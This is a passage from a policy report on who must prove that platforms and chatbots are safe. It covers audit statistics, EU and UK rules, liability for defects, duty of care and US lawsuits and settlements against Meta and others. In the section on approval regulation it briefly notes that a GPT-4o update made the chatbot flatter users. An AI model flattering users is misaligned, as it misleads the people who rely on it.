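| 2.0% | 85% | over 99% |

If the regulator must prove harm, a platform that harms 50% more people than the law allows passes 57% of audits. If the platform must prove safety, one that harms half as many people as the law allows fails 56% of audits. Larger audits reduce both kinds of error. In an audit of 10,000 users, only results between 84 and 117 cases of harm are inconclusive, so the burden of proof matters only for platforms whose measured rate is close to the limit.

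The result also depends on how certain the proof must be. The 95% level is a scientific convention, whereas civil courts in England and the United States generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not. An auditor who started with no view about the rate would conclude from 12 cases in 1,000 that there is about a 79% chance the rate exceeds 1%. Under the civil standard, the platform would lose no matter who bore the burden. A legislator who moves the burden therefore also needs to set the standard of proof.

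### Showing that a rare harm is rare

A limit of 1% would be far too loose for a harm as grave as a chatbot encouraging suicide. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, a service with 45 million users, the size at which the DSA's strictest duties begin, would harm 450 people. To prove that its rate is lower than that, a company needs a very long run of tests without a single case. If each trial has a probability p of producing the harm, the probability that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

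(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a company runs 1,000 trials without a failure, it can show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the upper bound is about three divided by the number of trials. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 if one failure occurs.

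A chatbot's maker could run 300,000 simulated conversations to measure how often the chatbot writes something dangerous in conversations of that kind, but this wouldn't show what happens to the people who read it. The conversations must also be independent, because 300,000 near-copies of one conversation would provide little more evidence than a handful. In a study of effects on people, each person counts as one observation. The ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI had 981 participants, so even if none of them had suffered a particular harm, it could only have ruled out rates above about one in 330.

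### When the authority must prove harm

A company's burden is lightest when it may do as it likes until an authority proves harm. *Europe Wants Platforms to Prove They Are Safe for Children* (Jahangir, 2026) describes current European law this way. The authority does carry the burden of proof, but under the DSA it has to prove something easier than harm. As *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains, the Commission can succeed by showing that a platform assessed or mitigated its risks badly.

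A rule that bans a feature only when it has certain effects is harder to enforce than an outright ban. Vermont's children's design code takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the state attorney general's final rules, autoplay, continuous feeds, notifications and rewards are unlawful only when a business uses them in a way that leads to compulsive use or impairs a minor's autonomy, according to Mayer Brown's *Vermont's Final AADC Rules* (2026). To enforce this against autoplay, the state has to link autoplay to compulsive use. Finding 12 compulsive users in 1,000 would not be enough, because some of them might use the service compulsively without autoplay. The state would need a comparison group of users without autoplay, which the company can create quickly but an outsider often can't.

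Vermont treats personalised feeds differently. A business may not use a minor's personal data to choose or rank media, except in cases such as a search or the minor's express request. To prove a violation, the state only has to show that the system used the data this way.

### When the company must assess and document

A legislator can instead require a company to look for risks, act on them and keep records. The authority then has to prove a failure in the company's procedures. The DSA takes this approach, and so does the KIDS Act, a bill that the US House of Representatives passed in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117 and that is separate from the EU proposal of the same name. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) reports that the House version omits the Senate version's duty of care, which requires platforms to prevent and mitigate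 specific harms through their design. The House version instead requires "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address a list of harms, and that list omits several mental-health harms in the Senate's text.

Under such a law, a platform with 12 compulsive users in 1,000 might face no penalty if it had measured the problem, considered remedies and recorded its reasons, while a platform with a lower rate and no records might be fined. This difference has some justification, because the required records provide the evidence that a stricter rule would need. But if the authority never checks the records against what happens to users, a company can satisfy the duty with paperwork alone.

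### When a design is unlawful in itself

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act's general test treats a practice as unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. An authority has to prove both, and the second is a claim about how people would have behaved without the practice.

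Chapter III of the proposal contains nearly twenty rules on matters such as paid random rewards, subscriptions, virtual currencies and addictive design. Under Article 5(4)(c), any breach of them is unfair in itself. According to National Law Review, the authority need not show that the practice was likely to affect anyone's decisions, and the old case-by-case assessment had made enforcement slow and uncertain. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for large cross-border infringements. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, which would apply 12 months after entering into force.

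How much this eases the authority's task depends on the rule. The proposal bans games from offering paid random rewards to minors. An inspector can open a game's shop with a minor's account, find a mystery box for sale and record a breach. The rule on addictive design is harder to apply. It covers only services whose design is intended to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or can reasonably be foreseen to do so, and the proposal doesn't define when use becomes compulsive or excessive. Users of these services must be able to switch off autoplay, endless content without pauses, notifications unrelated to their own activity, rewards for returning at set intervals and features that simulate personal relationships.

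If a language-learning app rewards people for practising every day and has no switch to turn the rewards off, the authority has to prove that the company intended the design to encourage excessive use or could have foreseen that it would. It doesn't have to prove that anyone practised too much. The company will reply that daily practice is how people learn languages. National Law Review suggests that the company's own data may settle the matter, since a company that tested and refined a feature to increase time spent can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the effect.

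That could give companies a reason to stop testing, or to stop writing down what they find. A company that never measured the effect of its rewards would be harder to convict than one that had. An authority could argue that the effect was foreseeable from other companies' experience, but requiring companies to test would be more reliable.

Even the general test would become easier to meet. The proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). An authority could therefore argue that a feed distorts the decision to keep scrolling, even if nobody buys anything.

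Critics object that, for adults, the proposal only requires an off switch. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, who says this places all the responsibility on users while the apps undermine their choice. The objection is strong, because the people who most need the switch are the least likely to use it. Van Brempt's political group wants addictive features to stay off until a user consents. The proposed EU KIDS Act is stricter for minors. Galissaire reports that Article 9 would bar social networks and video-sharing platforms from using designs "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use, and that it names features such as autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that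 these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

### When a court presumes the defect

The arrangements so far concern public authorities, but injured people can also sue for compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some of these claims easier to prove for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, which could cover a depressive illness but not a worse-informed electorate.

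Suppose a teenager develops an eating disorder after months of talking to a chatbot, and the family sues the chatbot's maker. The case could proceed as follows.

1. The family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the saved conversations and a doctor's report.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, such as test results and complaints from other users. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
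3. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.
4. If the company does disclose it but the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical or scientific complexity, the family needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whatever the family has shown to be likely.
5. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

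The directive's recitals give having to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of excessive difficulty, which closely fits chatbots. The family doesn't have to find the learned objective that produced the dangerous advice. A court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If the KIDS Act becomes law, claimants may argue that its design rules are such requirements, though no court has yet considered this.

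The word "likely" still sets a standard that claimants must meet. Suppose that 12 in 1,000 of the chatbot's users develop an eating disorder, compared with 8 in 1,000 similar people who don't use it, and that the chatbot explains the whole difference. It then caused 4 of the 12 cases, so without other evidence, the probability that it caused any particular user's illness is one in three. If courts read "likely" as "more likely than not", statistics alone would be enough only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk. The saved conversations might provide the missing evidence, but someone harmed by a feed usually has no such record. It is also unclear how far courts will treat a platform's feed as software instead of as a service or other people's content, which the directive doesn't cover.

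The company keeps several defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available at the time. Compensation also comes only after someone has suffered harm.

### When the company must show that it is safe

In July 2026 an expert panel appointed by the European Commission proposed reversing the burden of proof outright. Jahangir reports that the panel recommended restricting the access of social media and other digital services to children under 13 until the services demonstrate that they are safe by design. The panel also proposed a pre-certification system, under which services that children are likely to use would demonstrate compliance before entering the market. The Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September. Mondaq describes the proposal as reversing the burden of proof, and EU Child Participation's *EU Kids Act*, an official page for young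 people, says platforms "will need to prove that their services are safe".

The audit rules fall some way short of this. They apply to very large platforms and work in these steps:

1. A platform that already has this status submits a detailed compliance plan to the Commission within 30 days of the rules starting to apply. One that acquires the status later has four months.
2. An independent auditor, paid by the platform, examines the plan and the relevant features, and delivers a final report within two months.
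3. If the Commission finds shortcomings on the basis of the report, the platform has 30 days to propose corrections, and may take no more than 60 days to carry out each one.
4. The auditor returns to check that the platform has made the corrections.

InfoCom's *EU KIDS Act* (2026), a Greek account of the proposal, gives further details of the audit. The auditor must have or hire proven experts in fields such as child protection, child psychiatry, data protection and the design of interfaces and recommender systems. The company must give the auditor access to relevant information, data, documents and staff, and may not punish employees who talk to the auditor. These provisions would stop the company from deciding what its hired auditor sees. The company's yearly risk assessments and audits under the DSA would also cover its compliance.

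The platform goes on operating throughout, however. An audit that found 12 compulsive users in 1,000 would not remove the platform from children's phones, even if the platform couldn't show that the true rate was acceptable. The proposal also sets no acceptable rate. The Commission would have to identify shortcomings and, if it wanted to impose a fine, open proceedings and establish an infringement. According to National Law Review, neither the audit nor the Commission's silence about it amounts to a finding that the platform complies. The proposal therefore makes the company produce the evidence, but largely leaves it to the Commission to act.

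Deadlines may shift the burden of proof more than the wording does. In cases reserved to it, the Commission would have to send preliminary findings within 30 days of opening proceedings and try to reach a final decision within 90. The inquiry into TikTok took almost two years to reach preliminary findings. In 30 days the Commission can't run a trial or collect feeds from volunteers, so it would have to rely mostly on what the plan and the audit had already shown. If a platform's plan contained no measurements, the Commission could cite little except their absence, so the final law ought to make that absence a breach in itself.

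The proposal does reverse the burden of proof for a user's age. Services would have to treat every user as a minor unless they establish that the user is an adult, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *EU: Proposed KIDS Act Targets Online Child Safety* (2026). Within six months of the rules taking effect, social networks and video-sharing platforms would also have to disable any existing account whose holder they can't confirm is at least 15.

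Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative Safety*, propose a fuller reversal of the burden of proof for high-risk AI. A regulator would set thresholds for certain risks, and developers would have to present evidence that their activities keep the risks below those thresholds. The evidence could cover a model's behavior, internal workings and training. Developers would also describe their practices, including information security, safety culture and emergency readiness. An argument for safety backed by such evidence is commonly called a safety case. The proposal concerns dangers to global security, but feeds and companion chatbots need thresholds just as much, because without them neither regulators nor developers know how much evidence is enough.

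### Approval before release

The rules for medicines place the heaviest burden of proof on the seller. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed its trials and given permission, so it cannot sell the medicine if the evidence is inconclusive.

Politicians often compare platforms with other products, but approval rules differ from product to product. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told reporters in July that nobody expects children to design their own seatbelts. The founder of Kids Unplugged Belgium, a parents' group, compared social media with toys, medicines and food. Before sale in the EU, medicines need authorisation and car models need approval from a national authority, whereas toy makers can generally certify their own toys if they follow recognised standards. American carmakers also certify their own vehicles. Treating platforms "like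 other products" could therefore mean requiring anything from a signed declaration to years of trials.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine how well the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) system for approving medicines would suit the most capable AI models. They define approval regulation as minimum standards for experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They conclude that copying the FDA system unchanged would work badly, for four reasons.

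The regulated product is hard to define because companies keep changing their feeds and chatbots, whereas a drug tablet has the same ingredients every time. The regulator would have a constant backlog if every change needed approval, but a rule covering only large changes might have missed the GPT-4o update that made the chatbot flatter users.

The harms are also poorly understood. A drug trial measures outcomes that its designers chose in advance, such as blood pressure or survival, and nobody can estimate the probability of a harm they haven't thought of. Any arrangement that relies on tests has this problem, but approval makes it more serious because people may take a licence as proof of safety.

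An AI system's risks can spread beyond its users. A medicine's side effects fall mostly on the patient who takes it, but a social media feed that rewards outrage affects people who have never opened the app, because politicians start writing posts to suit it. A trial comparing users with non-users would miss this effect, since the change in politics reaches both groups.

Finally, responsibility is divided among companies. One may train a model, another may adapt it into a companion, and a third may put it in a game. Each can show that its part was safe under the conditions it tested, but the combination can still cause harm.

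These objections count more against copying the FDA's procedures than against approval in general. A regulator could license a defined use, such as a companion chatbot for 13-year-olds, and specify which changes require a new test. Carpenter and Ezell themselves expect better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to overcome some of the difficulties. Approval would still not detect rare harms. If a medicine causes no cases of an injury in a trial of 3,000 people, the injury's true rate could be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three, so regulators keep monitoring medicines after approval.

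### Why move the burden to companies?

The company usually holds the evidence. Outsiders learned what TikTok and Facebook knew about their own feeds only through an official inquiry and a leak. A company has a strong reason to disclose little when others must prove harm, but if it must prove safety, missing evidence counts against it.

A company can also run experiments that nobody else can. It can assign a random 1% of new users to a different feed with a few lines of code, and it probably does so already to measure engagement. Adding questions about sleep or regret would take little extra work. Moving the burden of proof to the company gives the job of producing evidence to the party that can do it most easily.

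Profit is another reason to make the platform prove safety. A platform earns money from the extra hours of use a design brings in, while users, parents and health services bear most of the resulting harm. If the authority has to prove its case, the platform also profits from every month the proof takes. This argument is weaker than the one about evidence, since a profitable activity isn't necessarily harmful, but it explains why voluntary testing tends not to go beyond measuring engagement.

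### Objections and replies

A company can prove that a named harm is rarer than a stated limit, and the rule of three gives the number of harm-free observations it needs. It can't prove that "this feed harms no one", but no sensible law would ask for that. Some critics object that nobody can prove a negative, and their objection is much stronger for unspecified side effects, because a company can't count cases of something that nobody has described. A law can require the company to look for such effects, but it can't reasonably require proof that there are none.

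Proof is also expensive. Eversheds Sutherland expects part of the cost of the KIDS Act to recur, because platforms would have to check the age of every new account holder and the largest would need annual audits. The cost would be easier to justify if the law required more evidence for more severe harms. A limit of 1% needs only 300 clean trials, so a company would have to run the 300,000 trials only for harms as grave as encouraging suicide.

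The evidence requirements also favour large companies, because the number of trials depends on the limit and not on the company's size. A start-up with 50,000 users needs as many trials as a company with a billion. The KIDS Act would also help established platforms by letting them skip new age checks for users they can already show to be at least 15. The proposal has no general exemption for small firms. According to Mondaq, the Commission's reason is that harm to minors doesn't depend on the provider's size.

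Even if each child faces the same risk on a small service as on a large one, the large service harms more people in total. At a rate of one in 10,000, a service with 50,000 users harms five people, and one with a billion users harms 100,000. A regulator could let small services operate on weaker evidence of safety and demand more as they grow, except where a single case would be intolerable. Requiring an audited compliance plan only from very large platforms partly does this.

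Requiring proof of safety also leaves some people without useful products. In the example at the start, a platform at half the permitted rate would fail to prove its safety in 56% of audits, and its would-be users would lose a product that was acceptable under the law. They may never know what they missed, whereas victims of a harmful product can complain. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s offers some evidence about the loss. John Livingstone of UNICEF Australia, quoted by Jahangir, says some young people who lost their accounts are glad, others feel they lost something important, and for most little has changed. He thinks it is too early to judge the ban.

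A staged release can reduce this drawback. The regulator could allow a new feature for a limited number of users, require measurements, and raise the limit as evidence accumulates. The company would still have to prove safety at each stage, but inconclusive evidence would delay the feature's expansion instead of leading to a ban. Staging works poorly for effects that appear only when everyone uses a feature, such as politicians changing how they write.

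A company that has to prove its safety will also look for favourable evidence. In the table above, a platform exactly at the limit has about a 3% chance of a result that seems to prove compliance. If it could commission twenty independent audits and submit only the best, the chance would rise to about 44%. Medical regulators and journals responded to the same problem in drug trials by requiring researchers to register them before they start. A platform that has to prove its safety should have to register every audit and every relevant experiment, with the baseline and the outcome to be measured fixed beforehand.

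### Weighing the two mistakes

A legislator can set the burden by comparing the cost of allowing a harmful feature with the cost of withholding an acceptable one. If H is the first cost, B is the second and q is the probability that the feature is harmful, then withholding it is the better choice when

q > B / (B + H)

Suppose again that "harmful" means a true rate above 1%, and that an auditor with no prior view examines 1,000 users. If allowing a harmful feature is nine times as bad as withholding an acceptable one, the authority should withhold the feature once q exceeds 10%, which happens at 6 cases. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 10 cases. If withholding an acceptable feature is nine times as bad, the threshold is 14 cases. The platform with 12 cases would have its feature withheld under the first two valuations and allowed under the third.

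Going without one feature of a product can do more harm than going without another, so the burden of proof can differ between them. A 13-year-old loses little if an app sends no notifications at night, so the company should have to show that they are safe before switching them on. A chatbot's memory that a child has talked about suicide might save that child's life, so an authority should have to produce evidence that the memory does harm before removing it.

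## What does a duty of care require of a platform?

A legislator who sets the burden of proof feature by feature has to know which features matter. Under a duty of care, the legislator doesn't need to know this, because a company must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm from any part of its product. Judges developed the duty in private lawsuits over things like contaminated drinks and runaway barges. Britain has turned it into a set of duties that a regulator enforces against platforms. In the United States, Congress has yet to agree on such a law, and users and state governments have sued platforms.

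### The elements of negligence

The modern British law of negligence goes back to *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). May Donoghue said she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought for her. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care not to injure foreseeable consumers of its product, even if it has no contract with them. The same reasoning suits platforms, since most of their users pay nothing.

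Suppose a platform sends a 14-year-old notifications at two in the morning, and she stops sleeping properly and becomes depressed. To win a negligence claim, her family would have to prove the following.

1. The harm was foreseeable. A reasonable company in the platform's position would have expected night-time notifications to damage some children's health. The family needn't show that anyone predicted this girl's illness. A company also can't escape by never having looked, if a reasonable company would have looked.
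2. Reasonable steps were available, such as muting notifications overnight.
3. The company breached its duty by not taking them.
4. The breach caused the illness.

Judge Learned Hand expressed the second and third points as a formula in 1947, in an American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Say that muting notifications would cost the platform $2 million a year in advertising, and that it has 10 million teenage users. If the notifications make one teenager in 10,000 ill, at an average loss of $5,000, the expected loss is 1,000 × $5,000 = $5 million, so leaving them on is careless. If they make one in 50,000 ill, the expected loss is $1 million and the platform has done nothing wrong. Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, but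 they make a similar comparison, and often only the company has the data to estimate P.

To decide causation, English judges usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the breach. California juries ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one but not necessarily the only cause. This gives the girl a better chance in California if she was also unhappy at school.

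### From private claim to supervised duty

A lawsuit comes after the injury and helps only people who can find a lawyer. In 2018 Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, began to set out an alternative in their work for Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation. Their main model was the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires British employers to protect their staff as far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors can act before anyone is hurt, and workers can't sue for a breach of the general duty itself.

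Woods and Perrin wanted large social media companies to owe their users a similar duty, with the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforcing it. Each company would measure the harms on its service, publish a plan to reduce them, carry out the plan and measure again. Ofcom would step in if the company's efforts fell short.

Under this arrangement, the regulator doesn't have to prove that the platform made any particular person ill, which is the hardest part of a private claim. It can look at whether the harms are falling and whether the company has done what it reasonably could. But the measurements will miss any harm that nobody has thought of.

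### The UK's Online Safety Act

The British government adopted the idea in a 2019 white paper, but the Online Safety Act that Parliament passed in 2023 sets out several narrower "duties of care" instead of one general duty. These mostly concern illegal content and content harmful to children. They apply to search engines and to services on which users can see each other's posts. Chatbots that interact only with their own user largely fell outside them, and the government has since promised to close this gap.

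A company must assess the risks on its service, including the part its algorithms play in spreading illegal material, and take proportionate measures to manage them. It must assess the risks again before making any significant change to the service's design or operation. Ofcom can fine a company that doesn't comply up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom publishes codes of practice that list recommended measures. A company that adopts the measures relevant to its service counts as having met the corresponding safety duty, an arrangement lawyers call a safe harbour. A company may choose other measures, but it must record them and explain how they meet the duty.

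The safe harbour gives companies certainty but weakens the duty's main advantage. If a new feature causes a harm that the code doesn't mention, a company that has followed the code can argue that it has done enough. The company must still assess risks, and Ofcom can challenge an assessment that isn't "suitable and sufficient". But part of the safety duty covers the risks identified in the company's own assessment, so a company that finds fewer risks has fewer to manage.

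The Act comes closest to addressing compulsive use in its rules on children's risk assessments. Companies must consider features that affect how much children use a service, and the Act gives autoplay as an example. But the harm these rules address comes from content. Companies must protect children from listed kinds of content, such as material that encourages self-harm, and from any unlisted kind that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. This open category could cover a genre of dieting video that emerged after the Act passed, but it would be hard to apply to a child who watches harmless cartoons until three in the morning.

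### Safety metrics for tests on live users

Platforms often judge A/B tests of changes to their recommender systems mainly by engagement. Ofcom's illegal content code, enforceable from March 2025, recommends that companies running such tests also collect safety metrics that show whether the change is likely to increase users' exposure to illegal content.

The measure applies only to services that already run tests on live users and that are at medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal harm listed in the code. It doesn't require anyone to test, nor does it set a level of exposure at which the company must abandon the change.

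A video platform might test a new ranking on 1% of its users and find that viewing time rises by 3%, views of illegal videos encouraging suicide by 20%, and viewing after midnight by 15%. Under the measure, the company should have the first two figures when it decides whether to launch. It doesn't have to collect the third, although the same test would produce it with almost no extra work. Extending the measure to sleep and compulsive use would be a small technical change, but Ofcom would probably need a wider legal basis than a code on illegal content.

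Ofcom's public enforcement has instead concentrated on age checks, in a drive that Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* (2026) describes. In March 2026 Ofcom asked the six platforms most used by children, including YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, to report on how they keep out underage users. In May it concluded that none of the platforms with a minimum age of 13 was enforcing it effectively. Age checks are easier to enforce than good design, since an inspector can test them by opening an account.

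Parliament has meanwhile moved towards a ban. An amendment of April 2026 lets ministers require platforms to restrict children's access, and the government has agreed to impose age limits or limits on features for under-16s. The law firm Slaughter and May warns that a ban could weaken the incentive to make platforms safer by design, because the children who would benefit most would no longer officially be users. The incentive would remain only if platforms' duties still protected older teenagers and the many younger ones who get round the ban.

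### Australia's promised duty

Australia started with a ban, and since December 2025 ten large platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts or face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The phrase comes from negligence law, but here it applies to a single outcome that the legislature chose. About 70% of the under-16s blocked from major platforms found ways to keep their access, according to figures from the country's online safety regulator that Slaughter and May cites.

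The broader duty has moved more slowly than the ban. An independent review of the country's online safety law recommended a general duty of care, and in November 2024 the government announced that it would legislate for one. It was still consulting on the design in late 2025, when the ban was about to take effect. A general duty would also require platforms to protect adults and the children who remain on them despite the ban.

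### The Los Angeles verdict

Thousands of Americans have sued social media companies for negligence. The companies' usual defence is Section 230, which shields them from liability for what users post. In November 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court refused to dismiss the first cases chosen for trial. She held that a platform could be liable for its own design if the design led to harmful exposure, according to ZDNet Korea's *美 법원 "SNS 청소년 중독 소송, 정식 재판 간다* (2025).

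The first plaintiff to reach a jury was a 20-year-old Californian, called K.G.M. in court papers, who had sued in 2023. She said that using YouTube and Instagram from a young age had led to compulsive use, depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled before the trial, which left Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the two main claims before the jury were that the companies had designed and run their platforms negligently and that they had failed to warn users of the risks.

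Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, used the companies' own documents to argue that the harm was foreseeable. In his opening statement he cited Google documents that likened some products to a casino and a message in which a Meta employee compared Instagram to a drug and the staff to pushers. He also relied on Project Myst, a Meta survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents. By Lanier's account, it found that children who had been through trauma or stress were especially prone to compulsive use, and that parental controls made little difference.

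The employee's remark is evidence of what some staff believed, but not strong evidence of what Instagram does to people. The survey matters more because of how the companies defended themselves. FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that they questioned whether social media addiction is scientifically valid and suggested that abuse by K.G.M.'s parents had caused her problems. If Lanier's account of the survey is right, a history of abuse would make her one of the children Meta had most reason to worry about.

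The jury deliberated for nine days and told the judge during that time that it was struggling to agree about one of the defendants. On 25 March 2026 it found Meta and YouTube liable, though not unanimously. It awarded $3 million in compensation and, having found "malice, oppression or fraud", another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's was $1.8 million. The jury decided claims of negligence and failure to warn, which depend on how the companies behaved. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) instead describes the verdict as treating the apps as defective products.

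A Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and Google had said it would do the same. Until an appeal court rules, the verdict is one jury's finding about one person and doesn't bind other courts. Meta's main public objection is that teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app. This is a strong objection to a scientific claim about teenagers in general, and the verdict shouldn't be read as evidence of an average effect. It is a weaker answer to a California jury, which needs to find only that the design contributed substantially to one person's harm.

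### Test cases that ended in settlement

Courts can't try thousands of cases separately, so judges choose a few as tests, and both sides use the results to estimate what the remaining cases are worth. None of the later test cases in Los Angeles has produced a verdict. In the next one, due for trial in August, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled and the plaintiff withdrew the claims against Meta. The first school district chosen for trial settled with every company.

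The autumn trial joined the claims of two teenagers, S.J. from Illinois and K.D.B. from Mississippi, who blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. after jury selection had begun, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. Snap, the only remaining defendant, planned to argue that Snapchat differs from Instagram because it is mainly a messaging service, as The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) explains. On 2 November, two days before opening statements were due, the plaintiffs' lawyers announced that Snap had settled too, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

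The public therefore doesn't know whether a jury would extend the Los Angeles reasoning to a messaging app, and it has lost the evidence that a full trial would have put on record. The terms are confidential, but Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* cites a Bloomberg report of the payment, based on anonymous sources. The same report counts about 9,800 pending cases, including some 2,000 from school districts. If Meta paid each of the other 7,800 claimants what the jury ordered it to pay K.G.M., the total would be about $33 billion. The real figure should be much lower, since many claims will be weaker and some may not involve Meta. Even so, an estimate of that size gives a company reason to settle the cases it fears most, which are also the cases the public would learn most from.

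### Meta's settlement with the states

State attorneys general have more staff and more legal powers than a family. They began investigating Meta in 2021 and sued in 2023, alleging that it had built features to exploit adolescents, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June 2026 a federal court rejected Meta's request to end the case without a trial, as the California Attorney General's Office reported in *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026). The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August and ended on 26 August with a settlement in which Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

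Press figures for the deal differ because they count different things. Meta expects to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, or $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met, including similar obligations for other platforms, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026). Figures of about $18 billion include a separate agreement with Texas, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Counts of the states involved also differ, because 29 were parties to the federal case and a coalition of 51 attorneys general, including those of the District of Columbia and three territories, joined the settlement.

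The table gives the main design terms for users under 18. It draws on the summary in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Hunton's reading of the court order, and DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* (2026).

| Feature | What Meta must do |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | Limit it to two hours a day in total, unless a parent agrees to more |
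| Overnight use | Block access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | Mute them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Continuous scrolling | Show a prompt after every 15 minutes |
| Feed | Offer a chronological feed of posts from the user's own connections |
| Like counts | Hide them by default |
| Cosmetic-surgery filters | Remove them |
| Reports of harmful content | Respond to 90% within six hours |

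If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the overnight block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The condition addresses the problem that a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, but it makes the stricter protections depend on companies that were not part of the deal.

Under the settlement, Meta and a committee of the states will choose an independent auditor. The auditor will examine how Meta carries out the terms, publish summaries of its reports, and review Meta's plans for correcting any serious gaps. It will have broad access to information and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers and others consider the auditor a key part of the settlement. New Mexico sued alone and won, but could not get an equivalent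 from the court. A jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and a judge later added $567 million to help remedy the harm.

Meta doesn't choose the auditor alone, which solves one problem with hired auditors. But the terms direct the auditor to check Meta's compliance, and a platform can comply perfectly with a two-hour limit that does nothing for teenagers' sleep or mood. The states could have researchers test whether the limits help. The terms apply only in participating states, and Florida refused to join and says it will go to trial. Researchers could survey teenagers in Florida and in neighbouring Georgia and Alabama, which did join, and compare how their sleep changes after the limits begin. The comparison would be imperfect because Florida has its own restrictions on children's accounts, but it would be far better than having no baseline and would cost little compared with $12.2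 billion.

The court order also states that it sets no standard of care and no precedent for states outside the deal. A plaintiff therefore can't cite it as proof of what a reasonable platform does, but other platforms can read it as a guide to what prosecutors want.

### Duty-of-care bills in Congress

A federal duty of care would apply to every large platform in every state. The Senate passed one 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of the Kids Online Safety Act, but the House never voted on it, and senators reintroduced the bill in May 2025. The bill would require platforms to use reasonable care, when designing features, to prevent listed harms to minors such as eating disorders, depression linked to compulsive use, and sexual exploitation. The duty would apply where a reasonable person would agree that the platform could foresee the harm and that the design feature contributed to it.

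This is close to negligence law, except that a federal agency is the plaintiff and the duty covers only the listed harms. Civil liberties groups object that platforms would remove lawful material about topics such as depression or sexuality, because deleting a post is cheaper than proving they took reasonable care with it. The drafters tried to address this by limiting the duty to design features. The version that the House passed in June 2026 drops the duty, and the two chambers would have to agree on one text before any version could become law. For chatbots, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care in a system's design.

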